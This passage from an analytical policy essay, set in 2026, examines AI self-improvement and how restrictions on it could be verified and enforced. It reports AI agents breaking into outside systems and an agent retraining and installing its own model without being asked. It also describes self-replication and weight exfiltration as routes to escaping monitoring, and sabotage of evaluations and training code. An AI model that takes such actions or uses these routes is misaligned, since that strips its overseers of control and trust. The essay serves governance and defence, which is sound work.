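Checkers may have contributed more through training than by saving researchers time. Naam expects AI to become superhuman soonest in fields such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, where a program can generate unlimited practice problems and mark the answers almost perfectly. A model trained this way improves on the kind of task that AECI measures. But the marking often needs only an ordinary test suite or proof checker, and developers had both long before AI could check software at human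 level. Human-level checking helps when AI builds good tests for tasks that had none, though OpenAI's agents, working on their own, still complete only a minority of their assignments to build training and testing environments.

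## Security skills as a route to the system's own code and weights

The fifth premise is that an AI system has, or can get, access to its own implementation and to enough computing power to make use of it. The agents that speed up research at Anthropic and OpenAI work with access that people have given them. Access is separate from ability, so a model could know how to improve its successor and still be unable to open the file that holds its weights. A much weaker agent can rewrite its own scaffold if it has the right permissions.

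| Action | Access needed | Computing power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the scaffold's code | Permission to open the repository | Almost none | Minutes |
| Change the running scaffold | Permission to edit the files and restart the agent | Little, apart from tests | Minutes to hours |
| Change the weights in use | A copy of the weights, and a way to put the new version into service | From one AI chip upwards, depending on the model's size | Hours to days |
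| Train a successor from scratch | Training code, data and a large data centre | Tens of thousands of chips for a leading model | Months |

A system that can break into a network might gain, without permission, an engineer's access to read the code, copy the weights or install new software. Taking over a data centre unnoticed is harder. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At roughly a kilowatt each, these chips draw about 100 megawatts, and their owner would soon notice if they stopped doing their assigned work.

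### What a copy of the weights makes possible

A copied model is exactly as capable as the original. The copy is the product of a training run and doesn't include the data, the training code or the chips. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. For a model with 27 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that makes

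6 × 27 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations

A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 190 years to repeat the original training run. Further training on 10 million tokens would take the same chip a little over an hour, though memory limits might require several chips or a method that changes only some of the weights. Whoever holds a copy of the model can therefore change its scaffold and adjust its behaviour with little computation, but can't repeat the original run.

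Language models have also begun to edit individual weights directly, without training. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a model that changed 131,072 of the 0.8 billion weights in a small language model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Editing 0.016 per cent of the weights can hardly have taught it much mathematics, so the edit probably brought out an ability the small model already had.

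In that case a large model, GPT-6 Astra, edited a much smaller one. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which an open-weights model with 27 billion weights edited itself on one chip in a few hours. Ten sessions produced three edits, the best of which raised the model's accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves.

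*Self-WSP* (2026) describes a loop in which gains could build up. The system applies each proposed edit to a copy of the weights and checks it on two separate batches of practice questions. If it keeps the edit, the changed model proposes the next one. This loop has the structure of recursive self-improvement (RSI), carried out in the weights, but that doesn't establish whether k (the ratio of each gain to the one before) is large enough to sustain it.

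So far, editing weights is far less reliable than editing code. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested several models on 42 weight-editing tasks. The strongest models could read small networks and write working control programs directly as weights, but they could not yet reliably repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. *Can an LLM Actually Reason* adds that a successful edit may come from search rather than understanding. That difference matters little for a system that keeps whichever edits score better, but it matters a great deal for anyone inspecting weights for hidden flaws.

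### The incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI agents being trained or tested entered outside organisations' systems without permission. TechTrenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* lists incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In the largest, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand the program that scored their test. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that an experimental version of Astra also gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that staff did not notice immediately.

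The accounts of the outside break-ins describe agents pursuing the goals of their evaluations. None, including the account about OpenAI's own infrastructure, reports an agent altering its own weights. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* describes a separate case in which a model wrote a new persona for itself into a summary of its progress on a coding task. This changed the text the model would read next but not its weights. OpenAI saw no difference in the model's behaviour afterwards.

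In a controlled experiment, an agent altered the model it ran on without breaking into any system. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a coding agent that was given a routine maintenance task on an application that used the same open-weights model as the agent. The agent trained that model further and installed the result, so future copies of the agent would also run on it. Nobody had told the agent to train or replace the model.

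The agent needed no unusual security skills, because its environment already gave it the weights, training tools and a way to install a new version. Irregular also showed that training started by an agent can remove a model's learned refusals and store recoverable information in its weights. Neither change makes a model better at research. The experiment is good evidence that agents will sometimes modify their own model when they can, but weak evidence that doing so would start a series of improvements.

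### Running on other machines

An agent that copied its weights out of a laboratory could escape the laboratory's monitoring, but it would need somewhere to run. *RepliBench*, a benchmark of 86 tasks from the UK's AISI, tests whether an agent can obtain money and computing power, copy weights, start a copy on another machine, and keep it running for a long time. The first five models AISI tested could rent cloud computers and copy weights with only simple protection, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

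Scores have risen quickly since. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows success rates on simplified self-replication tasks climbing from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent for the best models of 2025. Those results are from the third quarter of 2025, well before the models that took over AISI's hardest simulated network, so current models would probably do better.

UK AISI stresses that it has seen the improvement only in controlled, simplified environments. The benchmark also tests each ability separately. A model that fails an essential task probably can't replicate, but AISI does not claim that a model that passes them all could carry out the whole sequence. If a model had a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages and only one attempt at each, it would complete all four 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴). With three independent attempts at each stage, it would do so 77 per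 cent of the time. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a failed attempt alerts somebody who can stop the next one.

Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have already broken into systems and out of their test environments, but that full escape remains hypothetical. Even an escaped model would have trouble producing a more capable successor, because it would lack a large data centre. The escaped model could still improve its scaffold, train itself a little further, and try to earn or steal more computing power.

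### OpenAI's two pathways

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes two ways a model that helps with AI research could cause severe harm. One is unauthorised running or copying. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that research agents may have opportunities to obtain credentials or model weights.

A model could also corrupt research that people later rely on. It could mislead researchers about experiments, alter the code or results of an evaluation, produce unsuitable training data, or put security flaws into research software. OpenAI notes that such work might do no immediate harm but, if nobody caught it, could weaken the research and safety measures the company uses for future models.

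A system that corrupted the laboratory's own research would largely avoid the problem of getting enough computing power. If it influenced a training run, it would not have to find 100,000 chips, because the laboratory would supply them. Security skills would help it write a flaw that reviewers miss, but it could try with only ordinary access to the training code.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of sabotage in models working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and found no confirmed case. The models were older than Astra, and a test can miss sabotage it was not designed to provoke.

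### Thompson's compiler

In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how a compiler can pass a flaw to its successors while their source code stays clean. Programmers normally use the old version of a compiler to translate the new version's source code into machine instructions.

Suppose somebody alters a compiler in two ways. When it translates the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a secret password that always works. When it translates the source code of a compiler, it adds both alterations to the new compiler. The attacker can then delete every trace of them from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads that code will find nothing wrong, but each new compiler built with the old one will have the flaw and pass it on.

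David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, developed a reply that he called diverse double-compiling:

1. Take the source code of the suspect compiler and translate it with a second, unrelated compiler. The result should behave as the source code says, although its machine instructions will differ from the suspect's.
2. Use this result to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the new compiler with the suspect one, bit by bit.

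If the suspect compiler was honestly built from that source code, the two should be identical, provided that compiling the same input always gives the same output. The second compiler may be slow or have other faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same hidden flaw. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and applied it to the widely used compiler GCC. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but somebody still has to read that code to find out whether it is harmless.

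### Whether weights allow a similar check

For a neural network, the training code and data correspond to a program's source code, the training run to the compiler, and the weights to the machine instructions. No equivalent of Wheeler's check exists for a leading model. Repeating the training run would cost about as much as the original and would usually produce different weights, because thousands of chips add fractions in varying orders and the small rounding differences grow during training. Engineers can make a run repeatable, but this slows training.

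The nearest method is "proof-of-learning", which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The developer saves the weights at many points during training. An outsider then reruns a few stretches of the training from the saved copies and checks whether each run produces the next copy, within a tolerance. Other researchers have since found ways to forge such records. Even a perfect record would show only that the weights came from the stated code and data, and nobody can read trillions of words of training data the way a programmer reads a compiler.

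Training data can carry a flaw that no reader would recognise. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues had a language model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers. Another model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, although the lists did not mention them. The effect generally appeared only when both models came from the same original network. This suggests a partial version of Wheeler's idea. A developer could have an unrelated model produce the training data, then check whether a suspected trait disappears. The check is only partial because the developer has to know which trait to look for, whereas comparing two compilers reveals any difference.

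Inspecting the weights directly is not yet a substitute. *Can an LLM Actually Reason* describes a test in which a model could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter its users. It succeeded once it could examine their attention patterns, which show how a network uses different parts of a text.

### The same skills in defence

A laboratory can use these security skills to defend its own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. Engineers can repair any weakness the models find before an agent exploits it. Mondaq's *Houdini, Meet AI Agents* reports that Hugging Face used its own agents to detect and stop the intrusion before OpenAI contacted the company.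 AI reviewers can also search an agent's code for security flaws before the code enters the training system, which makes one way of corrupting research harder.

Defenders have advantages over an agent inside the system. They can read all the source code, test it for as long as they like and redesign the system, while the agent has to avoid attention. They can also add protections that don't depend on finding every flaw, such as limiting how fast data can leave. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, so copying them out at one megabyte a second would take more than eleven days. An agent would have to get around the limit or go unnoticed for that long.

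But a model that searches its own laboratory's defences might miss a flaw or leave one out of its report. Besides planting known flaws, a developer can have another company's model repeat the search. As with Wheeler's second compiler, the other model doesn't have to be better, but it must not share the first one's blind spots. Models trained on much of the same text may well have some blind spots in common.

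## What a restriction on self-modification would forbid, and how it could be enforced

Anyone drafting a restriction on self-modifying AI has to decide how to treat two cases in which an agent changes its own implementation. In Irregular's experiment, an agent retrained the model it ran on, though nobody had asked it to. In the other case, a maintenance bot fixes a bug in its own repository because an engineer told it to.

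Recent proposals leave much of this decision open. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), signed by about twenty organisations, asks governments for a common threshold for RSI but doesn't say what the threshold should measure. The Next Web's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US congressman Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legal "speed limits" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, a rule that needs a definition of "improve".

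### Five rules and five hard cases

A restriction could take at least five forms:

1. Own files: an AI system may not have write access to its own weights or code.
2. Approval: no change to an AI system takes effect until a person approves it.
3. AI research: developers may use AI in AI research only for certain tasks, or only up to a certain amount.
4. Computing power: developers may spend only a limited amount of computing power on such research.
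5. Tools: only licensed people may use the most capable tools for finding flaws and proving programs correct.

The table applies each rule to five cases.

| Case | Own files | Approval | AI research | Computing power | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent edits its own notes or prompt file | Forbids, if text counts as code | Forbids until a person reads the edit | Allows, unless the notes are about AI research | Allows | Allows |
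| A bot fixes a bug in the code that serves it | Forbids | Allows after approval | Unclear, since this may be maintenance | Allows | Allows, if its operator has a licence |
| Developers train a model on its own outputs | Allows, since the training program makes the change | Allows after approval | Restricts | Restricts only large runs | Allows |
| A model writes a kernel for its successor | Allows, since the successor is another system | Allows after approval | Restricts | Allows, since the work needs little computing power | Allows, if the laboratory has a licence |
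| A compiler compiles itself | Forbids, if the rule covers all programs | Allows after approval, if the rule covers all programs | Allows | Allows | Allows |

The rule against an AI changing its own files would have stopped Irregular's agent. It would also stop the harmless maintenance bot, but it would not stop the main loop, in which AI helps people build the next generation of models. METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mostly by assisting people, and Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that models already help make training data for the next generation. A company could double its pace of research this way without giving a model write access to its own weights.

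Prompt files are hard to restrict because they are text that works like code. *Layered Mutability* (2026) considers an agent that loads a file describing itself into every session. If the agent edits that file, it acts differently at once. Restoring the old file may not undo the change, because the agent may have stored memories while it followed the new one. But a rule against all edits to prompt files would also stop an agent from recording there that a certain test takes ten minutes.

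The AI-research rule comes closest to restricting the self-improvement loop, but someone has to decide what counts as AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that auditors enforcing a limit on risk would need to recognise the interactions in which AI is automating research. That is easy when a model designs a training method, but hard when it fixes a bug in a program that researchers also use.

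Computing power is easier to measure, but a limit on it misses improvements that need little of it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in one design. Another design might need only 10²⁴, because the model makes up the difference by reasoning for longer or trying more answers when it runs. The lower figure is a tenth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Limits on training also miss changes to the scaffold.

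*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a better test, which is whether a change that the system keeps affects how it produces its next improvement. A note on how to rewrite scaffolds passes this test, but a note about a user's favourite font doesn't. A faster training kernel also passes, since later experiments then take less computing time. Unfortunately, so does the compiler's first run on its own code, although its gains soon stop. The test identifies a loop but doesn't measure k, the ratio of each gain to the one before, and nobody can determine k from a single change.

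A workable rule would therefore have to use a substitute, such as which parts of the system a change affects. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) proposes "modification boundaries", which define the components a system may change and who can authorise the change. Drafters could set the strictest boundary around the training code, training data and tests that produce and judge the next version. The maintenance bot would then need only ordinary code review, but an agent would need permission from outside its team to edit its own test suite. The rule would still allow a long series of small gains from faster serving code.

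### Showing that nobody has changed the system

To enforce any of the first three rules, an inspector needs to know whether the running system is still the approved one. The inspector can check this in part with a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short number that a program calculates from a file. Under SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one of a trillion weights changes the fingerprint just as completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. At two gigabytes a second, a processor can fingerprint a terabyte of weights in about eight minutes.

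The fingerprint shows only that a file hasn't changed, not that it was safe to begin with or that the computer answering a request is using it. A provider could keep the approved weights on disk and run others. Cryptographers can prove which model produced an answer, but the proof takes hundreds of seconds per question for a model with billions of weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to milliseconds by replacing the full proof with statistical evidence. The provider commits to a record of the whole calculation, and the inspector checks a few randomly chosen paths through it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven open problems to solve before full proofs are practical, beginning with finding number formats that suit them.

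Code signing lets machines check that the developer has approved a version before they run it. After approving a version, the developer signs its fingerprint with a secret key. Each machine has a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them, and won't run anything without a valid signature. With "secure boot", the machine applies this check from the moment it starts, so an intruder can't simply replace the program that does the checking. Signing takes a fraction of a second, but the developer has to guard the key, and urgent repairs have to wait for the people who hold it.

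A valid signature shows only that somebody used the key. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds added a back door to an update before the company signed it. Thousands of customers installed the update because its signature was genuine. Signing also doesn't stop an agent from changing its notes and prompts unless the developer signs those too, in which case the agent can't take notes freely.

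Reproducible builds protect against that kind of attack. Several parties compile the same source code on separate machines and compare the fingerprints of the results. If one machine has added something, its fingerprint will differ. Programmers first have to remove everything that makes builds vary, such as the date that many compilers insert. The Debian project, which maintains a free operating system, has worked on this since 2013 and can now reproduce most of its packages. As with Wheeler's check on compilers, somebody still has to judge the source code, and the method works poorly for model weights.

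The last measure is separation of duties, an organisational rule that whoever writes a change can't also approve or install it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for agents that write new skills for themselves. The agent tests each skill in an isolated environment, a person approves it before it enters the permanent library, and the library keeps all earlier versions so that engineers can restore them. The guide advises developers to exclude weight changes from such systems.

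Separation takes more time and a second reviewer, and it works only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently misses 10 per cent of bad changes, 1 per cent get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of what the first missed, 5 per cent get through. *Evolutionary Safety* warns that using a different verifier doesn't ensure independence.

### Approval without understanding

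These records can show that an engineer approved a change, and when, but not whether the engineer understood it. That matters more as AI writes more of the code. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* points out that most frameworks for governing AI assume that a person can observe a system, judge it and intervene, while one developer's AI was writing more than 80 per cent of the developer's new code by May 2026.

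Suppose an engineer used to add 100 lines of code a day, and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour. Reviewing a day's code took half an hour. If output rises eightfold, as Anthropic reports for its own engineers, an equally careful review takes four hours. The reviewer can spend half the working day on it, read less carefully, or ask another AI to summarise the change, and the signature looks the same in each case.

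A company can test whether its reviewers properly check the changes they approve. It can slip known faults into the queue and count how many the reviewers reject, as it might with an AI checker. It can also ask reviewers to predict what a change will do before they see the test results. Both methods take up skilled people's time, and a reviewer who catches a planted bug may still be unable to judge whether a new training method is wise. National Law Review suggests a different remedy, taken from financial regulation, in which firms name a supervisor for each automated system. This makes the supervisor responsible and so gives them a reason to read the code, but it doesn't give them more time to read it.

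### The same tool for browsers and training systems

A critic of the tools rule can argue that the model that found 81 serious flaws in Firefox could search a company's training system just as well. The system's owners might use the results to repair it, or an agent might use them to break in. No test of the tool can separate these uses, because both depend on the same skill. A licence that kept the tool from attackers would also exclude the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software. The companies most likely to get licences are the large AI developers, whose research is the main concern.

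This objection is strong against the tools rule but not against restrictions in general, because a rule can restrict how a skill is used instead of the skill itself. Laws against burglary, for example, don't stop locksmiths from practising. A developer could let a model search the training code for flaws and report them, but forbid it to apply its own fixes to that code. To enforce this, an inspector would need to see which repository the model worked on, what it changed and who deployed the change. Code signing and separation of duties provide much of that record.

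A similar dispute has already arisen over export controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty countries coordinate such controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls this the closest precedent for international export controls on a category of software. Security researchers complained that the wording would stop them from sharing newly found flaws across borders. In 2017 the members kept the restriction on the tool but exempted its use for reporting flaws and responding to attacks.

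A rule about how a model may be used is hard to enforce when the use is easy to disguise. An engineer who asks a model to speed up matrix multiplication may be working on a video game or on the next frontier model. Scher notes that users, or the model itself, might phrase forbidden research so that an automatic filter misclassifies it.

### Why locks fail for open weights

A restriction on software works only while someone other than the user controls it. Anyone who downloads a model's published weights also controls the machine they run on, and can delete a signature check from the program that loads them. If the developer trained the model to refuse AI research, further training can remove that refusal, as Irregular showed for other refusals. Ansari finds the same weakness in every enforcement measure built into a model. Controls outside the model, such as a cloud company's filters, can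 still work, but a private machine has no such controls.

The remaining protection is that open models are less capable than the best closed ones, but they are only months behind. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the gap was about three months on average. Its 2024 study, which used a different method, had put the gap at about a year. Scher (2026) places the open-source community's knowledge of methods perhaps several months behind the frontier. Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability, especially if progress at the leading companies has doubled in speed. But a lock at those companies delays the spread of a given ability by only months.

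Having open weights doesn't give someone a large data centre. A limit on computing power therefore still has some effect where the own-files and approval rules have none, as long as large amounts of computing power remain necessary. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), once a dangerous model can run on a small cluster, governments would have to bring even small clusters together and monitor what the models on them are doing, including whether they are doing AI research.

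### Checking research from outside

Governments that agreed to limit AI research would want to check each other's compliance, and companies might too. Most proposals start with chips, because they are expensive, few factories make them, and a large data centre is hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors track chips and check how monitored data centres use them. Training runs below a set size would need no approval. The draft would also restrict research on algorithms, since better algorithms would otherwise make up for smaller runs.

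In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain how "compute accounting" could rule out a large secret training run. A data centre declares what its chips did each hour. Inspectors repeat some of that work on computers both sides trust, and compare the declared total with what the chips could have done. If the unexplained chip-hours are too few for the forbidden run, it can't have taken place there.

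The same method says much less about research. Take a data centre with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, and inspectors who can account for 97 per cent of its work over a month of 720 hours. The other 3 per cent is 216,000 chip-hours, or

216,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

The unexplained 3 per cent is about a thirtieth of the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which is too little for a very large training run. But Scher cites a finding that around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took about 10²¹ operations or less to develop. The unexplained computation would be enough for about 300 projects of that size. Eight good chips could complete one in under four days, and Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

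Results from small experiments may not hold in large networks, so anyone running a secret project would eventually want a large data centre, which would give inspectors a chance to detect it. Scher proposes that inspectors check the code of every training run on monitored chips for new methods. An AI could review the code and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would have to trust the AI too. Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms also includes a signed ledger of a company's code, filters on requests to models, and lists of the only models that chips may run.

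Other proposals each address one link in this chain. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre. Inspectors can later demand the data behind any fingerprint. If one record in a hundred is false, checking 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The device doesn't directly prevent secret work inside the building, but it makes it harder to get the results out.

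In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers switch for about ten years to chips that run existing models but can't train new ones efficiently, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. This restriction would also cover open-weight models. It would not stop an agent on such a chip from rewriting its scaffold or designing a better kernel.

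*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines six layers of checks, so that a cheat who defeats one still faces the others. Three layers rely on chips, network devices and sensors such as power meters, and three rely on people. The plan covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it does not cover small experiments. These proposals differ in their estimates of how much is ready.

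| Source | Closest to ready | Still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors who visit data centres and count chips | The vast majority of mechanisms, for years; one device that attaches to existing chips might take less than two |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes | Chip features, network devices and sensors, which a cheat could probably get round for now |
| Scher | Whistleblowers, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from staff | Most checks on what chips are doing |
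| Ansari | 15 of 20 mechanisms for controlling models in use, for which commercial technology exists | Protection against a capable state that runs the model itself, for which none of the 20 is adequate |

Ansari's count sounds the most hopeful because its standard is easier to meet. It treats a mechanism as deployable if a major provider already uses the underlying technology, whether or not that technology would withstand someone determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues, like Scher, find that most of the methods closest to ready depend on people disclosing what they know, such as whistleblowers.

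These methods will weaken if AI takes over the research. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI, which is few enough to interview but enough that one may report a secret project. Once models can do the work alone, such a project needs only chips and a copy of the weights. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that a pause gets harder to police as computing power grows, because a secret project then needs less time to reach the frontier where everyone else stopped. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring extends an agreement to month 31.8.

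## Whether companies and governments could make a restriction hold

Signed code, inspections and counts of chip-hours can reveal a breach, but someone must have the power and the will to act on it. Most rules on AI that improves AI are ones that developers wrote for themselves, and the developers also judge when those rules apply.

### What OpenAI's levels require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires only strong security controls for a model that reaches High, the lower of its two levels for self-improvement. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own harmful actions before large-scale internal use.

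Reaching High in self-improvement therefore doesn't oblige OpenAI to slow down. GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in November 2026, and OpenAI released it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying it had applied its strongest safeguards yet and tightened its internal security. He credits OpenAI for admitting the rating but doubts that the measures would be enough when they are most needed. One of them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), stops the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction.

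At the Critical level, which covers fully automated AI research, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This clause lets development resume once OpenAI has specified them in writing, although another part of the policy requires adequate safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

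The same clause applies to cybersecurity, and OpenAI has already had to use it there. In July 2026, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* reported concerns that OpenAI should already have halted. In early August the company said it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating and described the safeguards under which it would release the model. A Critical rating in self-improvement might also lead to a partial stop of some weeks, ending when OpenAI is satisfied with its own precautions.

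The rule may also change before then. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the policy now that its models are approaching or reaching the top levels. Most of the text dates from 2023, so there are good reasons to update it, but a limit does little to restrain a company that can change it before reaching it. Who applies the policy is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

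### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's commitment not to go ahead with a model if doing so would be dangerous. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the company's reason was that stopping would not make the world safer if competitors carried on. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change at Anthropic, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake. Mowshowitz replies that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes later promises harder to believe. Karnofsky's argument is strongest when rivals are close behind, which is also when a promise to stop matters most.

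The new version has separate lists for what Anthropic plans to do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company can change either list at any time, so Mowshowitz, in his second post on the policy, calls it a plan of action instead of a set of commitments. The policy's firmest parts are a risk report every three to six months and a requirement that senior executives, the board and the trust that oversees the company give approval before large advances in capability.

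The policy also has a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it:

- A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, compared with the pace before AI contributed much. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

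By that point Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to check for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment (whether they act in line with human intentions). The policy does not oblige Anthropic to stop if it crosses the threshold. It makes stronger recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally.

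Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 said that AI progress at the company had sped up by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But METR had also read the private version of the report, whose figures implied a factor of 1.97, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

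After METR published its larger study in November, Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, went further. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that, from her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed". On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

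Cotra and Anthropic therefore agree that the company has met its threshold, but Anthropic's reason depends on forecasts that outsiders can't examine. Anthropic reported its determination in an amended prospectus for its sale of shares, and Zinner found no separate announcement. The legal penalties for misleading investors gave Anthropic a stronger reason to disclose the acceleration than its own policy did.

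### Who decides when a company has crossed its line

In May 2026 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* criticised OpenAI's Critical level for coming too late. One way to reach that level is to build an agent that surpasses human research scientists, and Segerie argues that by then it would be too late to act. The other is to make progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. If that lasted six months, OpenAI would make two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to halt, and more if progress had already been speeding up before it reached five times. Anthropic's threshold is only a twofold speed-up.

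OpenAI's High level partly answers this criticism, because it gives an earlier warning and, under its policy, OpenAI should prepare for Critical once a model reaches High. But the only specific duty at High is to apply security controls, so a company could receive the warning and continue without slowing development.

Segerie also argues that nobody can measure the threshold. OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement precisely or name a test for a superhuman researcher. Even the best-measured trend, how long training methods take to double in efficiency, has a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. OpenAI also certifies its own results. According to its report on GPT-5.5, outside evaluators tested the model in biology and cybersecurity but not in self-improvement.

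Another clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without similar protection. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions narrow the clause, but OpenAI again judges for itself whether the last one is met.

Segerie proposes that an independent body should decide, and that developers should halt when models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. This threshold is much clearer than "superhuman", but applying it would require a large set of two-month tasks and reliable estimates of how long people take to do them, which would be slow and expensive to collect. In a discussion of the post, one participant who would prefer to stop now says such a line is appealing because people find it easier to accept a limit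 on something that hasn't happened yet.

Any threshold needs a rule for what to do when the evidence is unclear. METR's 95 per cent interval for the recent rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace. If a regulator set the threshold at two, Anthropic would have to act under a rule that required action unless the pace was clearly below two, but could continue under a rule that required action only once the pace was clearly above two. The choice between these rules could matter more than moving the threshold to 1.8 or 2.2.

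### The pauses of 2026

Several developers did hold back work during the year.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model Mythos | February to June | Safety, at the cost of part of its lead |
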